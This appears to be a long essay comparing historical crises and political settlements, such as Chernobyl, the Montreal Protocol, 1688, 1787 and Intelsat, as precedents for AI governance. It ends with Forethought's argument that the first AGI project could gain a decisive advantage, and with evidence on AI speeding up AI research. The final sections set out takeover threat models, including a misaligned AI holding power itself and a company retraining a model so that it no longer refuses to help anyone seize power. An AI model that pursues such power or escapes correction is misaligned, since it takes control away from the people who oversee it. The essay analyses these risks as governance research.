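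According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, Japan's nuclear industry announced a new operators' body in 2012, modelled on INPO and with more authority than the existing one. The INPO model was by then more than thirty years old, but the industry copied it only after its own accident, much as American drilling companies had accepted Britain's approach only after an accident of their own.

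### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. For about ten years, the chemical industry lobbied successfully against strict international controls. Governments adopted a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs.

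The ozone hole made the danger vivid, but other factors also helped bring about the treaty. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had alternatives it expected to sell at a profit. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, found the science convincing and helped win over an administration that usually disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises between governments. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined.

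Governments were already planning talks on a CFC protocol when the ozone hole was discovered, so they would probably have signed something without it, though the agreement might have been weaker or come years later. If the earlier work had not been done, the discovery would still have been frightening, but there would have been no accepted theory to explain it and no treaty to build on. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the discovery and thirteen years after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, and its supporters had spent most of those thirteen years on research and diplomacy.

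Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so waiting for undeniable proof would have delayed the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's designers started with modest cuts and made them easy to strengthen. Most of what the protocol now requires came from later amendments and adjustments, though one could reasonably call 1987 a turning point. Every country eventually ratified it, and together they have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

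### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

The reforms after the 2008 financial crisis built largely on existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which governments created to watch for risks across the world's banks, replaced the Financial Stability Forum. Basel III, which sets how much capital banks must hold, was the third agreement in a series. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the crisis mainly gave more power to central banks, finance ministries and other bodies that already existed. Still, banks probably wouldn't have accepted such large changes so soon without the crisis. The reforms have also lasted, and the board is still central to financial oversight almost twenty years later. Poorer countries that the crisis had hurt had little say in the new rules, which supports the warning about arriving unprepared.

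WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally because no organisation had the authority or a prepared procedure to act. The attack helped clarify what states consider unacceptable, such as disabling hospitals, but UN experts had already worked out the relevant norms by 2015.

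COVID-19 shows that the scale of a crisis is not enough to produce strong rules. More than 7 million people died according to official figures, and estimates of the full toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and governments had strengthened its rules in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. But the WHO couldn't enforce those rules, governments competed for vaccines, and the United States and China argued about the virus's origin.

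In 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, countries adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. But it has no direct enforcement, the United States did not take part, and governments adopted it without resolving how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Wilkinson and colleagues are probably right to treat it as a weak result for a disaster the size of COVID-19. Without the pandemic, though, there might have been no agreement, since neither SARS nor the 2014 Ebola outbreak had led to a new treaty.

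### Five conditions for an effective warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible to the public and to governments. The term is often used loosely for anything alarming, including scientific discoveries and demonstrations of new technology. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that warning shots are more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions hold:

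- An established body has both the technical knowledge to draft rules and the standing to bring rival governments together.
- People can tell what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders, so other countries have a stake in preventing it.
- Governments' political interests point towards cooperation.
- A workable solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions fairly well. Three Mile Island caused no harm across borders and led to no treaty. COVID-19 spread worldwide, but its origin was disputed and governments had strong reasons to put their own citizens first.

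These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The conditions also overlap, since a solution that industry can sell at a profit, like DuPont's, makes the politics easier. The condition that "political interests point towards cooperation" is nearly circular, because it comes close to meaning that governments want to cooperate. Anyone using the list to predict an AI treaty would need to judge those interests before the crisis, since afterwards it would be tempting to infer them from the outcome.

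AI currently does badly on several of the conditions. It has no equivalent of the IAEA of 1986, which had technical staff whom rivals trusted and decades of practice at bringing them together. The causes of an AI accident would also often be unclear, whereas the fallout from Chernobyl could be traced to one reactor. If trading systems from five companies crashed a stock market, investigators might spend months arguing over whether the models, the banks that used them or a hacker was responsible.

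Some of the missing preparation would take fairly few resources. For instance, governments could agree in advance on which AI incidents are serious enough to report to one another, as the IAEA's experts tried to do for nuclear accidents in 1984. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests proposed criteria against real incidents to see whether they identify the right ones. Early testing is worthwhile because a threshold written for one kind of accident can miss the next, and the 1986 threshold might have missed Chernobyl itself.

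### Whether the famous cases are misleading

Writers on AI governance usually choose well-documented cases that others already discuss, so their collections are prone to selection bias even when they include failures such as COVID-19.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries without picking out famous disasters. The countries had rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared changes in these ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the floods, storms and other natural hazards of the earlier period. They measured hazards by their number, deaths, economic losses and people affected, relative to each country's long-term average.

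Countries that had suffered more did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Deaths from natural hazards were almost three times the long-term average in Australia and less than half of it in Canada, and neither country's policies changed much.

This study is better evidence of the usual effect of disasters than accounts of Chernobyl are, but it has limits as a guide to AI. Governments scored themselves, and most scores changed only slightly. Floods are also familiar, so governments may learn little from a bad one. Chernobyl and the ozone hole were surprising, and a first large AI disaster might be too. The study also measured national policy, and a country that has just paid for rebuilding may have less money left for prevention. A shortage of money matters less for a treaty on reporting accidents.

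Defenders of the crisis argument can also reply that they never claimed crises usually lead to reform. Countries sometimes responded very differently to similar hazards. Chile's policies improved a great deal and Japan's hardly changed, although both suffered unusually deadly hazards. If preparation explains such differences, the average effect of disasters could be close to zero even though they matter a lot in prepared countries. But Nohrstedt and colleagues didn't test that explanation. A reasonable starting assumption is that any particular AI crisis will probably not lead to strong new rules, but that the odds are better if it surprises people and the groundwork is in place.

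### Treaties that came before a disaster

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. Both kept rival powers from placing certain weapons or making new territorial claims in places they had barely begun to use. No disaster in Antarctica or space had forced states to act, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined both treaties during the Cold War. The less famous treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material is another example, since it grew out of recommendations and review conferences. These treaties show that states can make binding rules without a catastrophe.

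The usual objection is that AI is harder to restrict by treaty. When the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, hardly anybody was making money in Antarctica, and countries that gave up the right to build military bases there lost little that they were using. AI companies already earn large revenues, and governments see their products as a source of military strength. The two treaties might therefore be better precedents for banning a use of AI that no state yet depends on than for limiting AI development in general.

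Fear may also have helped produce rules where no disaster had happened. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. These narrow agreements came before broader arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The missile crisis killed very few people compared with the war it nearly started. An AI near miss could have a similar effect if leaders understood how close they had come to disaster.

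### Whether to count on a warning shot

Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that a small disaster will persuade everyone else. One moral objection is that they are trying to prevent disasters, and hoping for one could make them careless about the people it would hurt. Wilkinson and colleagues share this concern. They say a crisis is neither inevitable nor desirable, and call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement in advance.

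A more practical objection is that people may not recognise the warning. Suppose an AI system used by many water companies makes a series of bad decisions and thousands of people fall ill. One town blames old pipes, another blames a software update, and a third suspects sabotage. The company that made the system might have the best evidence, but also the strongest reason to withhold it. By the time investigators find the common cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest. People who already knew that several towns relied on the same AI would see the connection much sooner.

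Even a warning that everyone understands could lead to more use of AI. After a cyberattack that used AI, the obvious response would be to buy AI for defence. After an engineered pandemic, governments might speed up AI research on vaccines. A military that saw AI win a battle would probably want more of it. People can also get used to small, repeated harms before anyone acts, and they will be reluctant to switch off an AI system that their economy depends on. In the worst case, the first unmistakable warning might come too late for any response to work.

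These are strong reasons not to wait for a crisis, but preparing for one can still make sense. Explaining the risks to the public, training technical staff and building trust between rival governments would be useful whether or not a crisis comes. Someone who expects a crisis to bring only a brief chance to make new rules might also hold back some criticism to keep the trust of the officials who will be in charge at the time.

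Governments can also learn from accidents that almost happened. International aviation rules require investigators to look into serious near misses as well as crashes, without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines can report mistakes more freely. A similar rule for AI companies would let governments learn from failures that hurt nobody, though governments would first have to persuade or compel the companies to report them.

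## How political orders were founded

The treaties on nuclear accidents and the ozone layer set rules for handling particular dangers but left the same governments in charge. Some settlements go further and determine who can raise taxes, command armies or overrule a government. People often date these settlements to a single year, such as 1688 or 1787, but in each case some scholars think much of the change came earlier or later.

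### England after 1688

In November 1688, the Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army, and King James II soon fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary, who was James's daughter, and in 1689 it passed a Bill of Rights that limited what monarchs could do. These events became known as the Glorious Revolution.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the Glorious Revolution made royal promises believable. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay his debts. But a king who is losing a war may not keep his throne long enough to need another loan, so he might do better not to repay. Lenders know this, so they trust him least when he is losing a war and badly needs money.

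The earlier Stuart kings had given lenders good reason to doubt that the Crown would repay them. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders got their money back only in 1628. Charles II partly repudiated more than £1 million of debt in 1672.

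After 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans. The wealthy people represented in Parliament stood to lose from a default and could now block one. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing because both sides had reasons to keep to it. King William got enough money to fight France, and he knew that Parliament's supporters had already removed two kings.

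Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

A lower interest rate could reflect more trust from lenders. Suppose a lender can either earn 3% safely or lend to the king for a year at 14%, with a chance q of losing everything. The two choices are equally good on average when (1 − q) × 1.14 = 1.03, which makes q about 10%. A lender willing to lend to the king at 3% must think there is almost no risk. But rates also depended on the kind of loan. In March 1694, the government took out one loan at 14% and another at 8%.

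### How sudden the English change was

The evidence from interest rates is the weakest part of the case. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, and that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman's *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* used the accounts of London's city government to show that the rates the city paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with Amsterdam's. This suggests that credit in London was already getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to 1688, though it doesn't show that anyone trusted the Stuarts, since the city and the king were different borrowers.

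Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was decisive but consider the interest-rate evidence misleading. Lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts, so more trust should have led mainly to larger loans rather than lower rates. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, explains that lenders might ration credit because charging an untrustworthy king more gives him a stronger reason to default. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

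To test whether William's large war alone explained the rise in government borrowing, Cox measured the loans that Parliament authorised each year as a share of the Crown's income. They averaged 5.3% under James II, 74.8% in the first years of William and Mary, and still 46.4% in 1699–1700, after the war had ended. Two years of peace are a small sample, but they suggest that Parliament's new role was not only a wartime measure.

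Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, looked for the change in a much wider range of evidence. He estimated the most likely year of a structural break in each of 58 data series on subjects such as crime, bread prices, wages and book publishing. Of these breaks, 29 came before 1688, compared with about 16 if they had fallen at random. Another 18 came from 1688 to 1710, about as many as chance would produce.

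This is good evidence that English society was already changing, but weaker evidence about who controlled the government's money. Sixteen of the 29 early breaks were not statistically significant, and many of the series measure overlapping prices and wages. The series closest to Parliament's powers, direct taxes and total government revenue, broke in 1689 and 1692, about when North and Weingast would expect.

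Murrell's legal evidence is more damaging to the original account. He examined the Bill of Rights and the 1701 Act of Settlement clause by clause and found that most of the clauses that lasted restated older rules, and most of the new ones failed. Pincus and Robinson reach a similar conclusion. Parliament had already abolished the king's special courts in 1641, and in 1667 Charles II had to accept a commission to examine his government's accounts. The new Declaration of Rights called only for Parliament to meet "frequently", yet Parliament has met every year since 1689.

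Pincus and Robinson therefore see the turning point as a change in how people used power, and they attribute it partly to earlier changes. Decades of growing trade had made merchants and manufacturers richer. Many of them supported the Whig party, which came to dominate the stronger Parliament.

Cox found a more specific mechanism. Parliament had given James II most of his revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six months, then for a year, so he always had to come back for more. Suppose a king has permanent revenue P and further revenue T that runs out in n years. If he discounts future money at a rate r, Parliament's threat to let T run out is worth this share of his income:

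T/(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

William and Mary had about £0.69 million a year in permanent revenue and another £2.21 million a year that Parliament could end within a year. At a 10% discount rate, Parliament's threat to end that revenue was worth 69% of their income, compared with 7% for James II.

The threat worked slowly. William resisted giving Parliament control over new public debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and his customs revenue was about to expire. Ministers gained the sole right to propose new spending only after 1706. Cox counts all of this as part of the revolution's settlement, so the watershed he describes lasted about seventeen years.

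*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, applies North and Weingast's argument to AI companies. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that tells its AI model Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The essay objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document and can rewrite it at any time, so outsiders have to rely on the company's good intentions, as James I's lenders relied on his. It proposes an outside board that could delay a model's release by 90 days. The history of 1693 suggests that such a board would also need to control something the company can't do without. Parliament had claimed rights over royal finance for generations, and William gave way when he ran short of money.

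### The United States in 1787

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, gave Congress no power to tax, and changing it required the consent of all thirteen states. In 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block a tax on imports.

The move to replace the Articles of Confederation began with a small meeting about trade. In September 1786, a dozen commissioners from five states met in Annapolis, and after two days they invited every state to a more ambitious convention in Philadelphia, according to the Bill of Rights Institute. Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* reports that six states chose delegates before Congress approved the convention in February 1787, and that Congress limited what the convention could do.

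The delegates ignored the limit. Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *1787 U.S. Constitutional Convention* reports that 55 took part and quickly decided to design a new system of government instead of amending the old one. Rhode Island refused to send anyone, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution.

The delegates also lowered the number of states that had to agree. Once nine states had ratified the new constitution, it would take effect among them, so Rhode Island could no longer stop the others. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. Virginia then ratified by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. If two delegates in New York had voted the other way, the new union would have had a gap between New England and the states to the south. These close votes are strong evidence that the result was still open.

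The United States had a new constitution within two years of the Annapolis meeting, but it took more than a century to build the kind of national government Europeans would have recognised. *Building a New American State* (Skowronek, 1982) describes the nineteenth-century government as a "state of courts and parties". Parties filled public offices with their supporters, and judges settled many questions that officials handled in Europe.

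Industry, national railways and conflict between workers and employers strained this system. Skowronek calls the response from 1877 to 1900 "patchwork", because politicians who owed their careers to the old system added to it instead of replacing it. In 1883, for example, Congress introduced competitive exams for federal jobs, but at first only for about a tenth of them. In 1887 it created a commission to regulate the railways, but within ten years the Supreme Court took away most of the commission's power over rates. Skowronek calls the period from 1900 to 1920 "reconstitution". Congress gave the army a general staff in 1903 and let the railway commission set maximum rates in 1906.

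The early patches were a form of layering, but the Constitutional Convention still shaped what reformers could build. It had divided power between Congress and the president, and a century later the two fought for control of the new agencies. Skowronek's account of how the administrative state developed therefore does not show that the convention was unimportant. The convention also left open whether a state could leave the union, and Americans settled that question in the Civil War.

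### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between 30% and 50% of its people. In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that small differences between western and eastern Europe led them to develop in opposite directions after the plague. As *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) summarises the argument, workers became scarce everywhere, so they could demand more. This weakened feudalism in the west, but in the east the lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger.

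The same shock could have both effects because a scarcity of workers gives them more bargaining power but also gives lords a stronger reason to use force. If a lord loses half his peasants, the survivors can threaten to leave for a neighbour who pays better. The lord can match the offer, or he can persuade his neighbours to send runaways back. That agreement is harder to maintain among many small landowners with a free town nearby than among a few large landowners who control the whole district. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, eastern lords had slightly larger estates and were slightly better organised, and eastern towns were weaker. Once the lords had won, they could use their power to weaken the towns and peasants further.

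Nagar and Eaves write that western lords did not cap wages, but English lords tried to. A royal order of 1349 and a law of 1351 set wages at pre-plague levels, but both were hard to enforce because employers competed for workers. This history fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than Nagar and Eaves's simpler version does, because lords in both eastern and western Europe wanted to hold down wages and only some of them could.

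The main objection is that much of the legislation that bound eastern peasants came long after the plague. Poland sharply restricted peasants' right to leave in 1496 and required at least one day of unpaid work a week in 1520. Russia bound its peasants fully to the land in 1649, three centuries after the plague arrived. By then, western cities were buying large amounts of eastern grain, which made forced labour more profitable, and nobles had won new powers from their kings. These changes might have produced serfdom in the east even without the plague.

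Defenders can reply that the plague made one outcome more likely in each region and later events reinforced it, as in the Pólya urn. That is possible but hard to test, because historians identified the important differences after they knew the outcome, and two regions can differ slightly in hundreds of ways. The case is better evidence that one shock can have opposite effects than that the years around 1350 decided the outcome.

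Nagar and Eaves expect AI to have a similar effect. They think countries' institutions will diverge more if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few places, and less if it improves slowly and spreads.

### The order after 1945

Countries that win major wars are briefly much stronger than everyone else. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asks why some of them use that strength to build institutions that limit their own freedom. A victor could instead dominate the losers and its allies, or withdraw. But domination is expensive, and the victor's lead will probably shrink. If it accepts some rules while it is strong, weaker states have less reason to resist it, and the rules may keep serving its interests after its lead is gone. In return, weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned.

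Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and finds that victors came to rely more on institutions over time. He thinks democracies are better at making such settlements because other governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because a democratic leader can't easily reverse a treaty alone. The United States in 1945 is his strongest case. It had by far the largest economy and the only atomic bombs, but it helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1949 it joined a permanent military alliance with Canada and ten European countries.

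Governments designed much of the postwar order during the Second World War. The British economist John Maynard Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White were drafting rival plans for the international monetary system by 1942. In July 1944, 44 countries agreed on a compromise at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire. American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats drafted the outline of the United Nations later that year, and 50 countries signed its charter in June 1945, before the war with Japan ended.

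The planners also had older institutions to copy. The League of Nations had failed to prevent the war, but it had given governments twenty years of experience with an international secretariat. The new International Court of Justice took over the statute of the League's court almost unchanged. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, became part of the United Nations system in 1946.

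Other parts of the order came late or not at all. Governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it. A provisional tariff agreement signed in 1947 served in its place until 1995. Most western European countries made their currencies freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958, so the monetary system worked as planned for little more than a decade before it broke down in the early 1970s.

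Ikenberry's critics also doubt that the institutions held the order together. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued that America's allies cooperated because they feared the Soviet Union. That fear explains NATO better than it explains the Bretton Woods conference, which Soviet delegates attended before the Cold War began. The main institutions also survived the Soviet collapse in 1991, as Ikenberry's theory predicts. Still, fear of the Soviet Union probably helped them through their first decades, and nobody can know how they would have done without it.

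### European integration

In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied the result in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and described a process called spillover, in which cooperation in one area creates pressure to cooperate in another.

Once the six countries had removed tariffs on coal, a German mine could in principle sell to a French steelworks on equal terms. But railways charged more for freight that crossed a border, so the common market in coal couldn't work properly without an agreement on transport. The new authority also created positive feedback from within, because companies and trade unions began to lobby it as well as their own governments, and its officials had reason to propose further tasks for themselves.

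Spillover creates pressure, but governments can resist it. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have created a European army. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from most of the Community's meetings for about seven months, partly to stop majority voting from spreading. By the mid-1970s, Haas had come to think his theory was becoming obsolete.

Others think crises drive each step. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the coal and steel plan, wrote in his memoirs that Europe would be built through crises and be the sum of their solutions. Recent history partly supports this view. In 2012, with several governments and banks close to collapse, leaders of the countries using the euro agreed to let the European Central Bank supervise their largest banks. In 2020, during the pandemic, the EU agreed to borrow up to €750 billion for a recovery fund, although several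 members had opposed joint borrowing for years.

But not every crisis had this effect. After more than a million refugees and migrants arrived in 2015, the EU planned to move 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other members. It moved about 35,000, and several governments refused to take part.

In *Failing Forward?* (2016), Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier combine the two accounts. Governments that disagree settle for an incomplete institution. Its gaps later cause a crisis, and the governments agree under pressure to the smallest repair that will work, which leaves new gaps. The euro began in 1999 with a common central bank, but each country went on supervising its own banks. When banks failed, the lack of a common supervisor became an urgent problem.

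This seems right for bank supervision. Without the euro, governments would have had much less reason to create a common supervisor, however bad the crisis became. But even with the euro, they would probably have kept control of their banks for many more years if the crisis had not happened.

### Intelsat

The founders of Intelsat, the first international organisation for communications satellites, scheduled its turning point in advance. In the early 1960s, the United States was the only Western country ready to build a commercial satellite network. European governments did not want to give the United States permanent control, but they had little to bargain with. Waiting would have improved their position, but it would also have delayed the satellites.

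In August 1964, the United States and a group of mostly European allies signed an interim agreement that postponed the hardest questions. Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised two years earlier, would manage the satellite system and hold 61% of the investment and votes. Later members could take up to 17% of the total, which would reduce each founder's share in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall to 0.83 × 61%, or 50.6%, but no lower. In return, the agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by an international conference.

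The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreement came into force in February 1973. It gave every member government an equal vote in a new assembly and limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board that ran the system. Comsat continued to manage the satellites under contract for six more years and then gave up that role.

The deadline guaranteed the weaker members a chance to reopen the terms, although the negotiations went on past 1970, when the founders had hoped to have permanent rules. The provisional tariff agreement of 1947 had no such deadline, and it stayed in place for almost half a century after the planned trade organisation failed.

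An interim period can also help the strongest member. Comsat gained experience during those years, and if it had become impossible to replace, the conference might only have confirmed its control. Other members kept some leverage because the network needed their ground stations and customers, and European countries were developing their own satellites. A leader that no longer needed its partners could refuse to renegotiate, even if it had promised to. The same risk applies to Forethought's proposal to govern AGI through a similar interim agreement.

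### Which readings survive the tests

1688 can be defended as a turning point in the control of taxes and borrowing. England could have ended up with a much stronger monarchy. The Crown had rewritten the charters of many towns to influence their elections, and of the 104 members of Parliament these towns elected in the mid-1680s, only one was a Whig. Without William's invasion, James might have kept enough power to rule without a hostile Parliament. But 1688 did not suddenly make English property secure or transform the economy, because too much of that change was already under way.

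The US Constitution was founded at a turning point, the convention of 1787. The Articles of Confederation had blocked smaller reforms, and the decision to let the new constitution take effect once nine states ratified it made an immediate difference. But the convention did not found the American administrative state, since most of the important agencies appeared about a century later.

The order founded after 1945 seems to have depended on both the war and the planning done during it. The US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War, and the United States might well not have joined a strong international body if a second war had not followed. Without the plans of 1942 to 1944, governments would have had to design everything after victory, when the United States and the Soviet Union were already falling out.

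The choice of time unit matters most for interpreting the Black Death. If we compare Europe in 1300 with Europe in 1700, the plague can look like the moment when east and west diverged. Decade by decade, though, the eastern laws arrive slowly and at different times in different countries. European integration has the opposite pattern. Measured in months, it is a series of summits and emergencies, but over seventy years it looks like fairly steady growth with some long pauses.

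These orders are all famous partly because they lasted. England had a more dramatic break in 1649, when Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords, but both were back by 1660. The settlement of 1689 kept the monarchy and restated many old laws, and it lasted much longer.

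## The argument that advanced AI will settle power at one moment

William III needed Parliament's taxes, and the American company that ran Intelsat's satellites needed its partners' ground stations. In both cases, the strongest party depended on people who could bargain with it. A project that controlled a powerful enough AI might not depend on anyone, because machines could do the work of its soldiers, officials and engineers. Forethought, a research organisation, built a turning-point argument on this possibility in *AGI and World Government*, published in January 2026. The argument has four premises:

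1. The first project to build AGI controls what its AI systems obey.
2. AGI sets off an intelligence explosion that is large and fast enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. The gains stay inside that project, so nobody else can keep up.
4. Nobody outside the project checks it in time.

If all four hold, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means it could dominate the world if it chose to. It would then be a de facto world government, whatever its legal status. Forethought gives examples, which it calls speculative, of such a project automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming other countries without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project might give its power away, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

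Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but it published the argument as work in progress and does not say that a world government is the most likely result. The premises affect one another, because a faster explosion makes it harder for rivals to keep up and leaves less time to stop the leader. If each of the four premises had a 50% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be about a 6% chance that all four hold. If a fast explosion raised the chances of the last two to 80% each, that would rise to 16%.

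### Whom the AI would obey

AI companies already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. No document covers every situation, so someone has to settle unclear cases and decide on amendments. Forethought expects that, by default, the governing board of the project building the first AGI would make the final decisions, and would therefore control both that AGI and the systems that came after it.

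This argument assumes that training will align the AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, argues that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their own researchers. If that is right, power might still shift at one moment, but the AI would hold it.

Even if the training works, the board may not be in charge. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI exists. A company could also train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, as Anthropic tries to do with Claude, but this would offer little protection if the company could quickly retrain the model.

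### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. Its best guess was that AI itself had caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considered that figure very uncertain.

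The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. But METR saw that evidence, so its conclusion is much stronger than a company's own announcement would be.

Anthropic employees reported a larger effect in informal polls, where those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Suppose people do half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time, or about 54%, so it goes only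 about 1.8 times as fast.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts. They estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, a company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

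Their simpler extrapolations give dates for the superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group's dates have also changed a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that a model the group published at the end of December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes to the forecasts. These dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but such large revisions within a year suggest there could be more.

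The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive should move earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, by contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of code changes. DeepMind based its conclusion largely on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. Its index of 92 tests rose 30% faster after 1 April 2026, at 0.118 points a month compared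 with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's ability to help build its successors had sped up the company's development and improved its models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he also said people would keep overseeing the process. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. A 30% speed-up could be hard to detect in a few months of noisy data, and Google had released three more versions of Gemini since Argon. But he gave no measurements, and he runs a company that competes for customers and researchers. The October report is better evidence about the months it covered, though progress may have sped up since.

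METR and DeepMind studied different companies, so they could both be right. Their findings show that AI is substantially speeding up research at one leading lab and may be doing so at another.

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so a doubled pace alone does not qualify. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months to build and each one after it takes 80% as long as the last. Any number of generations would then fit within 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months. But if each generation is also 25% harder to build than the one before, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and every generation takes six months. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident about this.

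### What a three-month lead means

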